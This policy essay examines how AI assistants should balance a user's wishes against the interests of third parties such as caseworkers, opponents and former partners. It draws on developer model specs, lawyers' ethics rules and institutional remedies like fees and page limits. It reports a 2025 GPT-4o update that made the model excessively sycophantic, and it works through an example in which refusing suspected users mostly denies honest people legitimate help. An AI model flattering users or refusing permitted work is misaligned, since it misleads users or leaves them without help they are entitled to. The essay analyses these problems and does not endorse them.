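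When a woman asks for help telling friends how her partner treated her, the assistant can help without deciding who is right by keeping the message to what she saw and heard. She can write "He read my texts every evening," which he can answer and her friends can weigh, but neither she nor the assistant is in a position to diagnose him as a narcissist. A factual account would probably also be more convincing to her friends. The assistant should decline to add an incident she admits didn't happen, and it should refuse to help her send his private photographs to his employer.

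### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced the current edition. OpenAI now organizes the document around five values. Three of them ask a model to follow what people intend, to be honest and open, and to respect human agency. The other two, minimizing harm and care, are the main ones that cover third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

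*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage from the Spec warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks "paternalism or worse." In the passage's example of an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but may not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The passage deals with the sender's regret and leaves out the recipient. Someone who wanted to protect the recipient would have to appeal to harm or care instead.

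Other examples protect third parties with almost no downside for the user. In one that illustrates the first row of the table, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. According to Clubic, ChatGPT should write a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf that doesn't mention his sobriety.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. The change may make little practical difference, but it raises a question of principle. A user can fairly accept side effects that fall on her, but she has no right to waive protections for other people.

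OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models should not autonomously pursue the goal of benefiting humanity, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everyone. The same reasoning would count against giving heavy weight to third parties' interests.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) distinguishes principals from third parties more explicitly. Principals, such as users and the businesses that build on Claude, are those on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should give weight to. Claude should also give weight to third parties' interests, but it should not take their instructions. In a negotiation, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing their interests. By this standard, the assistant in the salary negotiation may press the employer hard but may not deceive him.

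Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to decide things "within their own life and purview." That right covers the tenant's deposit but not, or not entirely, the caseworker's afternoon. Anthropic also calls paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, and counts unhelpfulness as a real risk and never a safe default. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should treat reliance as a problem only when the person wants to improve or wouldn't endorse the reliance on reflection. In the essay example, Claude would therefore need a reason of that kind to teach a student who asked only for an answer.

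The two documents would probably lead to similar answers to the four requests. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, as Anthropic acknowledges, but judgment works better in a case like the hospital complaint. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The invented death is one of the obvious cases. An example that required choosing between five minutes of the user's time and 40 of the caseworker's would teach more, and words such as "considerate" don't settle that choice.

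A model's behavior can also lag well behind its published rules. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. User-centered measures can also undermine a rule. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. OpenAI attributed this partly to an additional training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. A rule about caseworkers would face the same pressure from tenants' ratings.

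Who writes the rules also matters. Critics in Lawfare argue that Anthropic borrows the authority of constitutional law for a corporate product, keeps the final say for itself, and says little about the implications for users. Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, but in both documents a developer decides how to rank those claims.

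### What lawyers owe to the other side

Lawyers have long combined loyalty to one person with duties to others. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states follow in some form, the client chooses the goal, and the lawyer pursues it and keeps the client's secrets. The lawyer's duties to other people are narrower and depend on who they are.

A lawyer owes the most to the court. She may not lie to a judge or bring a frivolous claim, and she must point out binding law that goes against her client if the other side has missed it. She owes the opponent honesty about important facts and access to evidence. She may not use methods whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone. But she has no duty to get the opponent a good result, and a comment on the rules even treats exaggerating the price a client would accept as ordinary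 bargaining.

These duties suggest that an assistant should treat third parties differently depending on their role. It should be strictest about accuracy toward caseworkers, examiners and employers reading applications, who are in something like the judge's position because they need accurate information to decide fairly among many people. A letting agent or an employer negotiating a salary is an opponent, whom the user may try to beat. But padding a complaint so that the agent gives up from exhaustion would fall under the ban on tactics that merely burden the other side.

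The rules also allow a lawyer to raise moral considerations when advising a client, so mentioning the effect on a caseworker isn't disloyal in itself. They let her reveal a secret to prevent a reasonably certain death or serious injury, but that exception is far narrower than a practice of reporting students or angry tenants.

The comparison with lawyers has limits. An opponent in court usually has a lawyer too, and a judge hears both sides, but nobody represents a rival applicant in a conversation with an assistant. Unlike an assistant, a lawyer can investigate her client's story and can lose her license. Law firms also can't normally act for both sides of a dispute, but a popular assistant often does, as when the tenant and the agent both use it. The agent who loses two hours is then also one of the company's users, though the tenant's rating still doesn't count that loss.

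### Product defaults and judgments about individuals

A developer can protect third parties by measuring the effects of many drafts and changing what the assistant does by default for everyone, or by having the assistant judge in each conversation whether the user is about to wrong somebody.

An assistant can change its default without accusing any user of dishonesty. If readers in timed tests get through short complaints faster than long ones and decide them equally well, the assistant can start with short ones for all users. Users can ask for something else, and outsiders can check the evidence. But a default based on averages suits some people badly, such as the patient with six years of hospital records. Most people also accept defaults, as most employers did with their AI-drafted job posts, so a company that sets one is deciding the length of a great many letters, even if every user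 is free to change it.

An assistant that judges each user individually can catch things no default rule would, because only the conversation reveals that a user has made up a rival offer or means a message as a threat. But when the request doesn't make clear whether a third party would be wronged, even a fairly accurate judge makes many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a message accusing an absent partner, and 50 of the accusations are unfair. An assistant that spots 80% of the unfair accusations and wrongly suspects 10% of the fair ones would flag 40 unfair accusations and 95 fair ones.

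| | Suspected | Not suspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair accusations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Fair accusations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 people under suspicion, 95 (70 percent) are telling the truth. If the assistant asks what happened and when, those 95 have to answer a question, which may improve their messages. If it refuses, they lose its help with a real grievance, and the other 40 can still write their unfair messages themselves. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most users are honest.

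So defaults suit losses that depend on the form of the help, such as padding, and judgment is better for wrongs that the user's own words make plain. A developer who confuses the two could, for example, treat evidence that long complaints are weaker on average as a reason to suspect anyone who wants to send one.

### Leaving the remedy to institutions

Some people would argue that an assistant should help its user as fully as the law allows, and that courts, employers and universities should set rules that stop the help from harming others. An institution sees all the cases and can treat everyone alike, and people can challenge its rules. An assistant that protects third parties also achieves little if users can switch to one that doesn't. Pigou similarly thought the state might tax or prohibit wasteful competitive advertising.

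Fees are the most direct tool. Emma Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that employers could pay ten cents or a dollar to use AI for a job post. The fee would replace the effort that used to deter people with no real interest in hiring. If an employer's time is worth $20 an hour, the 3.6 minutes saved on each post are worth $1.20, and a loss to jobseekers six times as large would be about $7. A dollar wouldn't cover that loss, but it might deter employers who were only curious.

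Fees work less well when people are claiming something they are owed. For example, the complainants described earlier spend $20 worth of time with an assistant and stand to win $600. Someone with a strong claim can expect $480 on average, and someone with a weak claim $60.

| Rule | Strong claim, expected gain after costs | Weak claim, expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | $460 | $40 |
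| $50 fee | $410 | −$10 |
| $50 fee, refunded to those who win | $450 | −$5 |

The refundable fee deters weak claimants and costs strong ones $10 on average, but a person with $30 in the bank can't pay it, however strong the claim. If the ombudsman waives the fee for poor people, those with weak complaints again have reason to send them.

Britain tried a harsher approach in 2013, when it began charging up to £1,200 to take a claim to an employment tribunal. The number of claims fell by about two thirds. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees because they prevented access to justice. The evidence before the court gave no sign that the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, since the share of claims that succeeded hadn't risen.

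Length limits are gentler. In the earlier example of an office with a growing caseload, most of the extra reading was padding, and a limit could remove much of it without keeping anyone out. Many people used to find it hard to write concisely, and an assistant makes it easy. However, a limit needs exceptions for complicated cases, and somebody has to read the requests for exceptions. A form that asks for the date, the sum and the reason would also save reading. It suits common disputes better than unusual ones, and an assistant can help people who struggle to fill in forms.

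Liability would make whoever could have prevented a harm pay for it. US federal courts can already penalize people, with or without lawyers, for filings meant to harass or to drive up costs needlessly. Fining a layperson like the tenant for an invented citation seems harsh, because she may have no idea how to check one. The company behind the assistant is better able than she is to prevent such citations, so it makes more sense to hold the company liable.

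Taxes could apply to companies as well. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, by Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen, explains that taxing the electricity data centers use encourages them to use less, while taxing the capacity they reserve encourages steadier demand. Likewise, a charge for each complaint would discourage complaining, and a charge for each page would discourage padding. A tax on the amount of text an assistant produces would work more like the charge for each page, but it would also fall on a long explanation that only the user reads. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move to avoid a tax or pass it on to others. They also doubt that taxes suit harms to people's rights, such as loss of privacy, which would include many of the wrongs discussed earlier. Tax revenue could still help, for instance by paying for more caseworkers.

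An assistant's job is much simpler where an institution has set a sensible rule. It can tell the tenant that the ombudsman accepts three pages, and nobody has to decide how much the caseworker's time is worth. Many institutions haven't updated their rules, though, and changing a tribunal's rules may take years, whereas a developer can shorten its assistant's default letters this month. No institution governs some other effects. Nobody sets a page limit or a filing fee for messages between former partners, so any restraint has to come from the user or the assistant.
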